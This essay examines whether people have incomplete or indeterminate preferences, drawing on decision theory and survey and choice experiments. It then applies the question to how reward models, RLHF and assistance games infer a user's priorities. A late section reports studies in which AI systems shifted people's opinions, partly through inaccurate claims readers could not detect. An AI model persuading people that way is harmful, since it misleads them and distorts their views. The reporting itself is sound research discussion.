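Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, contrasts choices like Mina's with ties. A tiny improvement to one option breaks a tie, but it would not settle Mina's choice. For example, if you have picked a charity and only need to choose between paying by Visa or Mastercard, and Visa offers to add 0.5% to your donation, you should obviously use Visa.

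According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at the argument in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Those versions were about preference. Raz, Derek Parfit and others later applied the argument to the question of which of two options is better, regardless of what anyone prefers.

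Step 4 assumes that Mina's preferences fit together in the usual way, which people's preferences don't always do. The first and third steps raise a more serious problem. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate. It isn't right to say that Mina prefers law, but it doesn't follow that she doesn't prefer it. Similarly, it isn't quite right to say that Geraldine believes her son smokes, but we can't conclude from this that she doesn't believe it. If it is indeterminate whether Mina prefers law, the first premise isn't true, and the argument doesn't prove that she has a gap. It still shows that she isn't plainly indifferent, since a plainly indifferent person would plainly prefer the improved career.

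### Many utility functions at once

A single utility function can't represent a gap, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of standard utility theory without the assumption that people can compare any two alternatives. Aumann (1964) had to correct two of its theorems, which needed stronger assumptions than he had first made. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that we can represent such preferences by a set *U* of utility functions. The rule is

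*x* ≽ *y* if and only if E[*u*(*x*)] ≥ E[*u*(*y*)] for every *u* in *U*,

where E[*u*(*x*)] is the expected utility of *x* according to *u*. The result holds if the person's preferences obey the other standard axioms and the possible outcomes meet a technical condition, which any finite list of outcomes does. The set of functions is also unique in a sense that the paper defines.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which *U* contains only two functions.

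| Saturday event | Family-heavy function | Work-heavy function |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming gala | 10 | 6 |
| Client workshop | 6 | 9 |
| Client workshop with free lunch | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Optional webinar | 3 | 5 |

A person with these functions has a gap between the gala and the workshop, because the functions rank them differently. She prefers the workshop with lunch to the one without, but adding lunch doesn't close the gap. She would prefer the workshop to the gala only if it gained at least 4 points on the family-heavy function, so quite a large improvement could also fail to close the gap. (*Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* discusses "huge-improvement" versions of the argument as a seemingly more promising route to incomparability.) But she definitely prefers the gala to the webinar, since both functions rank the gala higher.

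The mathematics is very similar to that of supervaluationism. If we read the columns as precisifications, "she prefers the gala to the webinar" is supertrue, and "she prefers the gala to the workshop" is true on one precisification and false on the other. So the same numbers could describe a woman who definitely has no ranking of the gala and the workshop, or a woman for whom it is indeterminate how she ranks them. In the second case, each column is an acceptable way of describing her.

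### Is "better than" vague?

Philosophers have argued about this choice mostly in terms of which option is better. John Broome thinks that apparent gaps are cases of vagueness. On his approach, we hold Mina's musical career fixed and compare it with a range of legal careers, from dreadful to superb. Music is better than the dreadful ones and worse than the superb ones, but in a zone between them neither music nor law seems better. The zone is hard if the claims "law is better" and "music is better" are both false there, and soft if each claim is neither true nor false.

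Broome's argument that the zone is soft depends on his collapsing principle: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Suppose the zone is hard but has blurred edges, as we would expect, since no exact salary makes law the better career. Near the upper edge, there are legal careers for which it is false that music is better but only borderline whether law is. By the collapsing principle, law is better in those cases, so they aren't borderline. A hard zone would therefore need sharp edges, which is implausible, so Broome concludes that the zone is soft throughout.

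The principle is doubtful, though. Suppose two men have the same number of hairs, except that one also has a wisp of fluff that is a borderline case of a hair. It is false that the man with the wisp has fewer hairs, but it is borderline, and so not false, that the other man has fewer. The corresponding principle for "fewer" would wrongly imply that the other man definitely has fewer hairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several published counterexamples, and Gustafsson adds another.

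One can reject the collapsing principle and still accept vagueness. Gustafsson himself appeals to indeterminacy when he criticizes the small improvement argument. Other defenders of vagueness appeal to simplicity. We already have good reason to think evaluative words are vague, and if vagueness explains the hard cases, we have less reason to add gaps or new relations between values.

### Chang's fourth relation

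Ruth Chang does add a new relation. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such things "on a par". For instance, she thinks that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and that their fields were too different for us to call them equally creative.

To show that Michelangelo and Mozart are still comparable, Chang imagines a sculptor slightly less creative than Michelangelo, then another slightly less creative than that one, and so on down to a sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference of a single kind can't make two comparable things incomparable. Each sculptor differs only slightly from the next, so all of them, including Michelangelo, must be comparable with Mozart.

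Anyone who has thought about vagueness will be wary of this argument. If we start with a man who is six foot six and reduce his height a millimetre at a time, similar reasoning seems to prove that a man who is five foot is tall. Someone who thinks the comparison is vague can say that it gradually becomes indeterminate whether Mozart is more creative, with no single step at which this happens.

Chang has another argument that hard choices are not cases of vagueness. Suppose Jack has to sort people into two piles, bald and not bald, and Herbert is a borderline case. Jack can put Herbert in either pile, and afterwards he has nothing left to wonder about. But after we choose between two careers or two important duties, we often go on asking whether we chose rightly.

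### Conflicting values as indeterminate weights

Williams defends a version of Broome's view against this objection. He suggests that when two values conflict, the overall value of an act is

*Ax* + (1 − *A*)*y*,

where *x* is its value by one standard, *y* is its value by the other, and *A* is the weight of the first standard. For some conflicts, no single weight is determinately correct. In one of his examples, you can give to an arts charity or a charity for homeless people. The arts charity scores 20 for the arts and nothing for relieving suffering, the homeless charity scores 25 for relieving suffering and nothing for the arts, and *A* could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

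If *A* is 0.4, the homeless charity wins by 15 to 8. If *A* is 0.6, the arts charity wins by 12 to 10. So it is indeterminate which you should choose. If we add one point to the arts charity's total, the scores become 15 to 9 and 13 to 10, and the choice is still indeterminate. Indeterminate weights therefore explain why small improvements don't settle the choice. To make the arts charity better on every weighting, we would have to add more than 7 points.

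Williams replies that Jack feels no lasting doubt because nothing depends on what he does with Herbert, and that we should compare hard choices with borderline cases in which the stakes are high. He imagines a woman, Alpha, who is about to enter a cabinet that will scramble her mind and body, making it indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is the same person as Alpha. Alpha will receive some luxuries, and in return either Omega or a stranger called Beta must do forced labour. Alpha has to choose which of them it will be, but Omega would have to work twice as hard for twice as long.

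If Omega is Alpha, Alpha should choose Omega, because then the person who does the work will also have had the benefit. If Omega is someone else, Alpha should choose Beta, who would suffer less. The difficulty comes from an indeterminate question about identity, not from competing values. Yet it would seem callous to toss a coin, and Alpha might well keep wondering whether she had done the right thing. Williams's explanation is that by choosing, Alpha commits herself to one answer about whether she is Omega, but an equally careful person could have committed to the other. So Alpha has to admit that her way of reaching the answer is unreliable, and she will be tempted to reopen the question.

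This reply is good if we share Williams's reaction to the case, but some people may think that Alpha should treat Omega as partly herself and give Omega's suffering a corresponding weight, which would remove much of the dilemma. Williams also faces a problem that Miriam Schoenfield raised. Suppose a fair coin has decided which of two sealed envelopes sends your money to the arts charity and which to the homeless charity, and you can't tell which is which. Someone then adds a small bonus to the left-hand envelope. That envelope now has the higher expected value on every weighting, so you should choose it. Schoenfield thinks that a bonus of this kind doesn't settle a hard choice, and Williams has to disagree. Using a set of utility functions leads to the same verdict as Williams's view, so anyone who agrees with Schoenfield needs a different account of gaps too.

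The gap, vagueness and parity accounts all lead us to expect the same behaviour when an option is slightly improved, so Dana's program couldn't find out which account was right by offering her a free lunch at the workshop and seeing whether she changed her mind.

### Having no ranking

The accounts do differ about what is true of her, as the next table shows using the two functions from the earlier example. The middle column gives the results if the functions together describe a definite gap. The last column gives the results under the supervaluationist rules if each function is one precisification of "prefers".

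| Claim about the gala and the workshop | Determinately incomplete preference | Indeterminate preference |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers the gala | False | Neither true nor false |
| She prefers the workshop | False | Neither true nor false |
| She is indifferent | False | False |
| She prefers one of them | False | True |
| She has a gap | True | False |

For supervaluationists, "she prefers one of them" can be true even when it is indeterminate which one she prefers. Some readers will find this odd, but supervaluationists already accept the same oddity in "Dana believes it or she doesn't". If some precisifications give a woman a complete ranking and others leave a gap in it, it is indeterminate whether her ranking has a gap.

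A determinately incomplete preference is therefore a definite fact about a person, much as being undecided is. Dubra and colleagues derive their set of functions from facts of this kind. Their theorem assumes it is settled, for any two options, whether the person likes the first at least as much as the second. When that is indeterminate, the theorem doesn't determine which functions belong in the set, and we again have to argue about how much to weigh what she says against how she lives.

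A woman whose preferences have a definite gap between family and work would probably say that she doesn't rank them. She wouldn't argue for either, and a small improvement on one side wouldn't make her prefer that side. Dana, however, argues that family matters more but arranges her weekends as if work did. What she says and does partly fits preferring family and partly fits preferring work, but little of it fits ranking neither. So her preference is better described as indeterminate than as incomplete.

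Some of her other preferences can still be determinate. For example, she may clearly prefer the gala to the optional webinar, since neither her words nor her habits favour the webinar. If the program wrote "no preference between family and work" in her profile, that would be true of the woman with the gap, as long as nobody read it as indifference. For Dana, it would be another definite description that only partly fits. A more accurate profile would record that she puts family first when she talks about her priorities and work first when she plans her weekends, and that she would skip the webinar in either case.

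## Does asking people what they want find an attitude or create one?

Dana's program could send her the message "Gala or workshop?", and she would probably reply within a minute. Her reply might report a preference she already had, or the message might have led her to form one on the spot, but the program would receive the same word either way.

Psychologists, economists and political scientists have run many experiments relevant to this question. Few of these researchers were thinking about indeterminacy, so we have to consider whether noise, low confidence or ignorance (including ignorance of one's own preference) could explain their results instead.

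### Answers that change between interviews

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) reported on a survey that asked the same Americans the same political questions several times over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Their party loyalty was much steadier. The least stable answers were about whether government or private business should handle things like housing. Converse thought many people had never considered the question before the interview and wouldn't consider it again until the next one.

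He concluded that many people had no real opinion on such questions and made up an answer to oblige the interviewer. The simplest version of this idea is that a share *s* of people never change sides and everyone else tosses a coin. The proportion of matching answers is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.65,

so *s* is 0.3, and 70% of people have no opinion. But suppose instead that everyone has a definite opinion and gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Answers match when a person is right both times or wrong both times, so

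(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.65,

which makes *e* about 0.23. Christopher Achen defended a view of this kind in 1975. He argued that people's true attitudes are very stable and that vague questions cause most of the error.

The second equation also fits people who have only a leaning: the thoughts that come to mind favour one side on 77% of days and the other side on 23%. More interviews could eventually distinguish coin-tossers from people who misreport a definite opinion. (A third interview wouldn't be enough, since under both models 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times.) But no number of interviews could distinguish misreporting from leaning, because the arithmetic is identical. Unstable answers alone therefore can't show whether people have definite opinions.

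Other researchers have often found the same instability but disagreed about what it means. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) reanalysed interviews from 1956 to 1960 and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly on the grounds that a person can have an attitude and still vary her answers.

In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), Zaller and Feldman tried to find out what people were thinking when they answered survey questions. Interviewers telephoned 457 Americans in May 1987 and reached 360 of them again about a month later. They asked about a guaranteed standard of living, aid to black Americans and the level of government services. Half the sample described what came to mind before answering each question, and the other half did so just after. About 40% of people gave reasons on both sides of an issue in a single interview,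 and about two-thirds did over the two interviews.

Most people probably weren't answering at random, because they had relevant things to say. One man in an earlier study by Jennifer Hochschild couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at people on welfare who refused to work. His answer could easily depend on which thought came to him first. In 1987 Zaller and Feldman favoured the idea that one dominant consideration settles each answer. Their 1992 article, *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed instead that people average over whatever considerations are on their minds.

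People can have reasons on both sides and still hold a definite opinion, just as a judge can list the best arguments for each party and be sure who should win. The study rules out complete ignorance of the issue for most people, but it can't distinguish an indeterminate opinion from a conflict between two definite concerns.

The interviews may also have affected what they measured. Answers to these three questions were unusually stable, and Zaller and Feldman attribute this to the short gap between interviews and to people having to discuss their ideas. If discussion did make the answers more stable, some people may have settled on an opinion because an interviewer asked them to explain their thinking.

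### Prices that depend on a random number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. Each student first said whether she would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, then gave the most she would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

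The students' comparisons were much more consistent than their prices. Whatever a student's number, they generally offered more for the better of two wines. In other experiments, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The first figure they had considered continued to affect how much they asked for when the noise was longer or shorter. They may have started with no particular price in mind and then used their first answer as a guide to the rest.

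Later results have been weaker. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found little effect of random anchors on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and gambles. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated one of the noise experiments and found a much smaller effect, which wasn't statistically significant. Random numbers seem to influence prices in some settings, but we shouldn't assume they can triple what people will pay.

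Even the original result has more than one explanation. A student who had never bought a cordless keyboard might not know what it was worth to her, so she might start from the number in front of her and adjust too little. She could still have had a definite limit that a week of shopping would have helped her discover. To show that she had none, the researchers would have needed to give the students time and experience, then check whether the high and low groups moved towards the same price.

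### Letting people leave the question open

Most experiments on choice make people pick an option, so a person with no preference looks like someone who has one. To avoid this, several economists have let participants say that they can't rank the options.

Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, asked people at the University of Nottingham to compare lotteries with sums of money. One lottery, which offered a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17, appeared next to a table of guaranteed amounts from £17 to £35 in steps of 50p. For each amount, people could say they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or unsure which they preferred. The researchers analysed answers from 79 people. On average across the lotteries, 87% of them were unsure over some range of amounts. For the lottery described here, the range was £3.73 wide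 on average.

Everyone also had to mark the exact point at which they would switch from the lottery to the money, and real payments depended on that mark. Someone who was unsure between £23.50 and £26.50 still had to choose a point, so a researcher who saw only the marks would have found a precise value for every person and every lottery.

People weren't rewarded for reporting the unsure range accurately, so they might have reported one to be helpful. Two findings count against this. When people saw some of the lotteries again later in the session, their ranges didn't systematically shrink or grow. Wider ranges also went with more variable switching points, so the reports were related to how people behaved, though they did little to explain the well-known violations of standard decision theory that Cubitt and colleagues also looked for. However, someone who had a definite preference but didn't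 know what it was would also say "I'm not sure about my preference."

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, gave people a reason to answer carefully. The 639 people in their main sample compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank either gamble higher, rank both the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm learned from their rankings and chose between two new gambles for them. It ignored any comparison marked "don't know", so it made sense for people to choose that answer when a ranking wouldn't reflect their real preferences.

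In Nielsen and Rigotti's study, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know. People gave that answer in only about 3% of all comparisons, which sounds very different from the 87% in Nottingham. Much of the difference probably comes from the design. The amounts in the Nottingham table rose in 50p steps, so they were bound to include some that made the choice hard, while many of Nielsen and Rigotti's comparisons were easy. When Nielsen and Rigotti used more complicated and ambiguous gambles, 76% of people said "don't know" at least once.

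The same people also made the comparisons without the "don't know" and "the same" options. Their choices were less consistent, and 95% of them reversed at least one clear preference they had stated in the other version. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal gaps people are unaware of. But accidental reversals alone could produce the 95% figure. With 50 comparisons, someone who reversed each answer by accident 6% of the time would have about a 95% chance of reversing at least one. The reversals also clustered on the questions that other people had marked "don't know", which is better evidence, though people also make more slips on hard questions.

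This experiment better separates gaps from ignorance about the world. Someone may be unable to choose between two insurance policies because she doesn't know how likely she is to fall ill, or because she doesn't know how much risk she can tolerate. Information about her health would help only with the first problem. Of the people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% left at least one comparison open, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told people the exact odds, just as many left a comparison open. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to have come from people's attitudes to risk.

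Two other experiments also point to incomplete preferences. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the people chose as a model with incomplete preferences predicts, and the paper found that mistakes couldn't explain the pattern. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), some people could put off a choice and others had to make it. Most of those who put choices off fitted a model of incomplete preferences better than one of ordinary rational choice. The people who had to choose became more consistent during the experiment, despite receiving no new information. The paper describes this as evidence that they learned their preferences by introspection, but they would also have become more consistent if they had formed preferences as they went along.

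*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) has the most careful of these designs. People bet on which of two shapes had the larger area, and could choose one shape or let chance decide between them. They also stated, as one number or a range, what odds would make an ordinary lottery as good as each bet. Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes and then splits her bet evenly. Halevy and colleagues prove that, given some weak assumptions, nobody with complete preferences would do this, even someone who likes to hedge. Many choices in the experiment fitted the standard theory, but a good number of the others violated even these weak conditions.

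So a researcher can rule out indifference and a preference for hedging without relying on what people say about themselves. But one of the two shapes was larger, and everyone wanted to bet on it. The difficulty came from people's beliefs about the shapes, whereas Dana knows what a gala and a workshop are.

None of these designs separates a definite gap in someone's ranking from a case where it is indeterminate how she ranks the options. People who fit neither description neatly may be common. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found signs of both gaps and cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in its data.

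### Defending an answer one never gave

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time. Most people explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

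Someone who fails to notice a swap may still have had a preference. She may have found the two faces about equally attractive, or paid little attention once she had chosen. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, interviewers helped some people describe in detail how they had made their choice, and these people noticed most of the swaps.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used the same method on moral opinions. They asked 160 people to mark how far they agreed with statements about moral principles or current issues. They then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements, leaving the marks unchanged. When people read the statements aloud and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first marked.

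*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) tested whether such changes last by altering people's answers to questions about political issues. In the first experiment, which had 140 participants, some people only confirmed their altered answers, while others also gave reasons for them. People corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results, though a replication by a different team would be stronger evidence.

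This is the clearest evidence that a survey can change the attitude it is supposed to record. It doesn't show that the attitude was indeterminate beforehand, since people can also abandon definite opinions. Politically involved people didn't correct more of the alterations, though we might expect them to if alterations worked mainly on unsettled opinions. People with better analytical skills did correct more, so careful checking may matter more than firm opinions. The researchers could have tested this by measuring how each person talked and acted on the issue for some weeks before the experiment.

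Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people come to like an option more after choosing it, and report that this happens most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Some of the older studies have a statistical problem that M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen described in 2010. If ratings are noisy, a person's choice gives information about her preference that her first rating missed. Her second rating will then tend to agree with the choice even if her preference never changed. To avoid this problem, a researcher has to randomize what people choose or what they think they chose, as a secret swap does.

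### Opinions after talking to an AI

A system that asks questions may also suggest answers. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later opinion survey leaned towards that side. As in the choice-blindness experiments, people endorsed views that came partly from somewhere else. The study showed that suggestions can change opinions, but it did not establish whether people had settled opinions beforehand.

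The largest recent experiments test whether conversation changes people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. In the first two studies, the AI systems moved ratings by about 14 points relative to the control group. Elite debaters, who had prepared their arguments and could win cash bonuses, moved them by about 8.

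The researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Most people may have returned to a definite opinion they already had, but people with mixed dispositions would also have returned to giving mixed answers. The average of 1.9 could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

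People may have been forming opinions from new information. The AI systems were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and they lost their lead over the debaters when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell them apart, so we can't treat the changed ratings as better-informed versions of the old ones.

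Hackenburg and colleagues also tested 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded and found that the AI's lead over human persuaders varied significantly with two of them. The lead was larger among people who had agreed less with the proposal at the start (8.7 points against 3.7) and slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 against 5.4). Neither characteristic measures how settled an opinion was. Someone who rates a proposal at 50 may have thought about it for years and found the arguments evenly balanced, or may never have heard of it. A rating of 20 doesn't show a settled opinion either, since the same person might have given a 60 if the question had come up in a different conversation.

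### A study that could tell the difference

A better study would observe people before asking them anything. Suppose several hundred parents let a calendar program record for two months how they talk about work and family, what they book and how they feel about it afterwards. The researchers would then select the parents whose words, plans and feelings conflicted, and randomly divide them into three groups. One group would answer a question about their priorities after looking at family photographs, another would answer it after reviewing a project they were proud of, and the third would not be asked anything.

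Everyone who answered could say that she preferred family, preferred work, ranked them equally, didn't rank them, didn't know, or found that none of these descriptions fitted her. The researchers would repeat the question in the same setting and in different ones. They would also give people relevant facts and time to think, and test whether a small improvement to one option changed their answers. A month later, they would compare all three groups' calendars. The table shows roughly what to expect if one description were true of most of the parents.

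| Before the question | Answers in the two settings | After facts and time to think | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite preference, careless answers | Scattered around the same preference | Less scattered | All groups alike |
| Definite preference, not yet recognised | Easily swayed | Both groups converge | Asked groups alike and more consistent |
| Low confidence | Hesitant in both | More or less confident | Depends on what they learned |
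| Definite gap | Mostly "I don't rank them", even after a small improvement | The same | All groups alike |
| Indeterminate preference | Often confident, and different in each setting | No convergence | Back to the mixed pattern, or still following the answer they gave |

The most informative comparison is between the second row and the last. If the parents already had a preference, those who started from the photographs and those who started from the project should discover the same one. If the two groups settled on different answers and were still following them a month later, while parents who weren't asked carried on as before, then answering probably gave them a preference they hadn't had. The early records matter because a parent whose words and habits already agreed might also change after looking at photographs, and then the researchers would have changed a definite preference rather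 than created one.

Even this study couldn't settle the philosophical dispute, because someone who believes in separate stores of attitudes could say that the photographs drew on one store and the project on another.

The existing experiments support the conclusion that asking people what they want sometimes creates or changes an attitude, but not that it always does. Converse's voters were consistent about their parties, and the people in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment could rank about 97% of the gambles. If Dana's program asked whether she would like to attend the optional webinar, her "no" would almost certainly reflect a preference she already had.

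The program's question about the gala and the workshop is riskier, especially if it asks Dana for reasons or offers her a sentence to approve. If she replies "family first" and repeats it a week later, the program can't count the second reply as independent confirmation of the first. She may be reporting what she had always preferred or remembering what she told it last time.

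## What goes wrong when a system assumes a definite attitude?

Once Dana has answered, her program has to turn the answer into something it can act on. The usual methods treat the answer as evidence about a preference. If she has no definite preference on the point, they still produce a number, a ranking and a booking, and nobody could tell from the booking that she had no definite preference.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates three problems in specifying what an AI system should aim at: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want, and keeping up when what they want changes. Dana's case doesn't fit any of these. If the designer has already decided that the program should do what Dana wants, and Dana hasn't changed in ten years, only the second problem remains, and we can solve it only if there is a fact about what she wants.

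### Where each method expects a fact

The main methods of value specification look for the answer in different places.

- Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that Dana was pursuing one goal, more or less competently, in all the weekends on record.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes that each output already had a value for the rater before she compared it with another, and that differences in value explain her choices.
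- Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot straight from the comparisons. The formula behind it still assumes that the rater has a reward function.
- Training on written principles, as in "Constitutional AI", assumes less about any one user. But Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that the training still settles the trade-offs between objectives in advance, by combining them into a single score.

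Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same observation about the first three methods, which all treat a reward or utility function as a good model of human preferences. Even if the function is meant only as a model, it can add rankings that the person never gave.

### How a free lunch decides Dana's Saturday

A reward model gives each option a number *r*. In the standard version, the probability that a rater picks A over B is a logistic function of the difference,

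P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β set to 1. If the rewards are equal, the rater picks each option half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%.

Let A be the client's workshop, A+ the same workshop with a free lunch, and B the swimming gala. Over several months, the program shows Dana each pair 100 times, mixed in with many other draft weekends, and makes her choose. She picks the workshop over the gala 50 times, and the workshop with lunch over the gala 50 times as well. But she picks the workshop with lunch over the plain one 95 times. Her choices show the pattern that the small improvement argument relies on.

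No three numbers can reproduce these answers. The even splits require A and A+ both to equal B, and so to equal each other, while the 95% requires a difference of about 2.9 between them. The program therefore looks for the numbers that make her answers most probable. At the best fit, the model predicts the right total number of wins for each option. We can set *r*(B) at 0, and by symmetry A+ then gets some number *x* and A gets −*x*. Since A+ won 50% of its comparisons with B and 95% of those with A,

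1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) + 1/(1 + exp(−2*x*)) = 0.50 + 0.95 = 1.45,

which gives *x* ≈ 0.66. The rewards are 0.66 for the workshop with lunch, 0 for the gala and −0.66 for the plain workshop.

| Comparison | Dana's answers | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop with lunch over gala | 50% | 66% |
| Gala over plain workshop | 50% | 66% |
| Workshop with lunch over plain workshop | 95% | 79% |

A program that maximises reward will always choose the workshop with lunch over the gala, and the gala over the workshop without lunch. Dana never expressed either ranking. Lunch made no difference to her when the alternative was the gala, yet it now determines where she spends her Saturday. A client who worked this out could get all her Saturdays by providing lunch.

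More data wouldn't help. If Dana answered 10,000 times per pair in the same proportions, the rewards would still be 0.66, 0 and −0.66, with a margin of error ten times smaller.

A careful designer could notice the problem by comparing the last two columns of the table, since an even split would be very rare if the true figure were 66%. But that check needs all three comparisons. Suppose the program had never shown Dana the workshop with lunch next to the gala. Rewards of 0 for the gala and the plain workshop and 2.9 for the workshop with lunch would then fit her answers perfectly, but they would predict that she picks the workshop with lunch over the gala 95% of the time, which is further from the truth than 66%.

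Dana might still have a definite ranking and give these answers, if she found some comparisons harder than others. She can easily see that lunch improves a workshop, but comparing a workshop with a swimming gala is hard, so she might make many more mistakes about the second. In that case the formula is wrong only about her mistakes, and a better account of them would recover her real preferences. But the program would give a ranking even if she had none.

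### Asking a question that has no answer

A reward model of this kind gives the program one set of numbers, which it treats as correct. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different approach, the assistance game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes its three principles: the system's only objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them from her behaviour.

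In the simplest version, the system can act at once, do nothing, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person approve it or switch the system off. Suppose the gala is already in Dana's calendar, and the program is considering replacing it with the workshop. It assigns equal probability to the change making her better off by 4 and making her worse off by 6.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1.
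- If it does nothing, the value is 0.
- If it defers and she knows what she wants, she approves only the change that is worth 4, so the expected value is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

Deferring is best here, even if Dana gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, which lowers its value to 0.5 × 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 6 = 0.5. But if the program were certain that the change was worth 4, it wouldn't ask, because acting would be worth 4 and asking Dana only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to someone who makes no mistakes is never worse than the alternatives, but deferring to someone who makes mistakes can be worthwhile only if the system is uncertain about what she wants. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a system learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A system that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, while systems that tracked their uncertainty sometimes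 did.

That is a good reason to prefer an uncertain assistant to a certain one. But the program is uncertain only about which reward function Dana has, and it assumes that she has one. The 2 points it expects from asking come entirely from learning whether she would gain 4 or lose 6. If neither is true of her, her reply can't settle the question, but the program will still ask and revise its estimates to fit what she says.

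Suppose the program assumes that Dana prefers either the workshop or the gala, and that she reports her preference correctly 80% of the time. Each answer of "workshop" then multiplies the odds that she prefers it by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Starting from even odds, three such answers in a row bring the odds to 64 to 1, and the program is more than 98% sure. If it always asks during office hours, and Dana at her desk says "workshop", it will soon be nearly certain that she prefers the workshop. If it always asks on Sunday evenings, it may become just as certain that she prefers the gala. In both cases it will have little reason to ask again.

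Even if the program asks at random times and Dana's answers vary like coin tosses, it usually won't stay near 50:50. Only the difference between the two totals affects the odds, and after 100 answers there is about a 76% chance that the totals differ by at least four, which makes the odds at least 256 to 1. So the program will usually assign more than 99% probability to one preference, and chance will determine which one. Adding a third hypothesis, that she is indifferent, could prevent this because it predicts an even split. But if the program concluded that she was indifferent, a free lunch would again determine its choice, since a small improvement should break a tie.

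### When a forced choice looks like a mistake

Benavoli and colleagues want to let people say that they can't rank two options. Their argument starts from what happens when people aren't allowed to say so. Suppose a person has two utility functions and, when someone makes her choose, combines them with a weight *w* that varies from one occasion to the next. With the two functions from the earlier example, the gala scored 10 and 6 and the workshop scored 6 and 9. She picks the gala when

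10*w* + 6(1 − *w*) > 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*),

which is to say when *w* is above about 0.43. If *w* varies widely on either side of that, she will often reverse herself. Adding lunch only moves the threshold to 0.5, so it may not change her answers much. But lunch adds half a point on both functions, so she picks the workshop with lunch over the plain workshop whatever *w* is.

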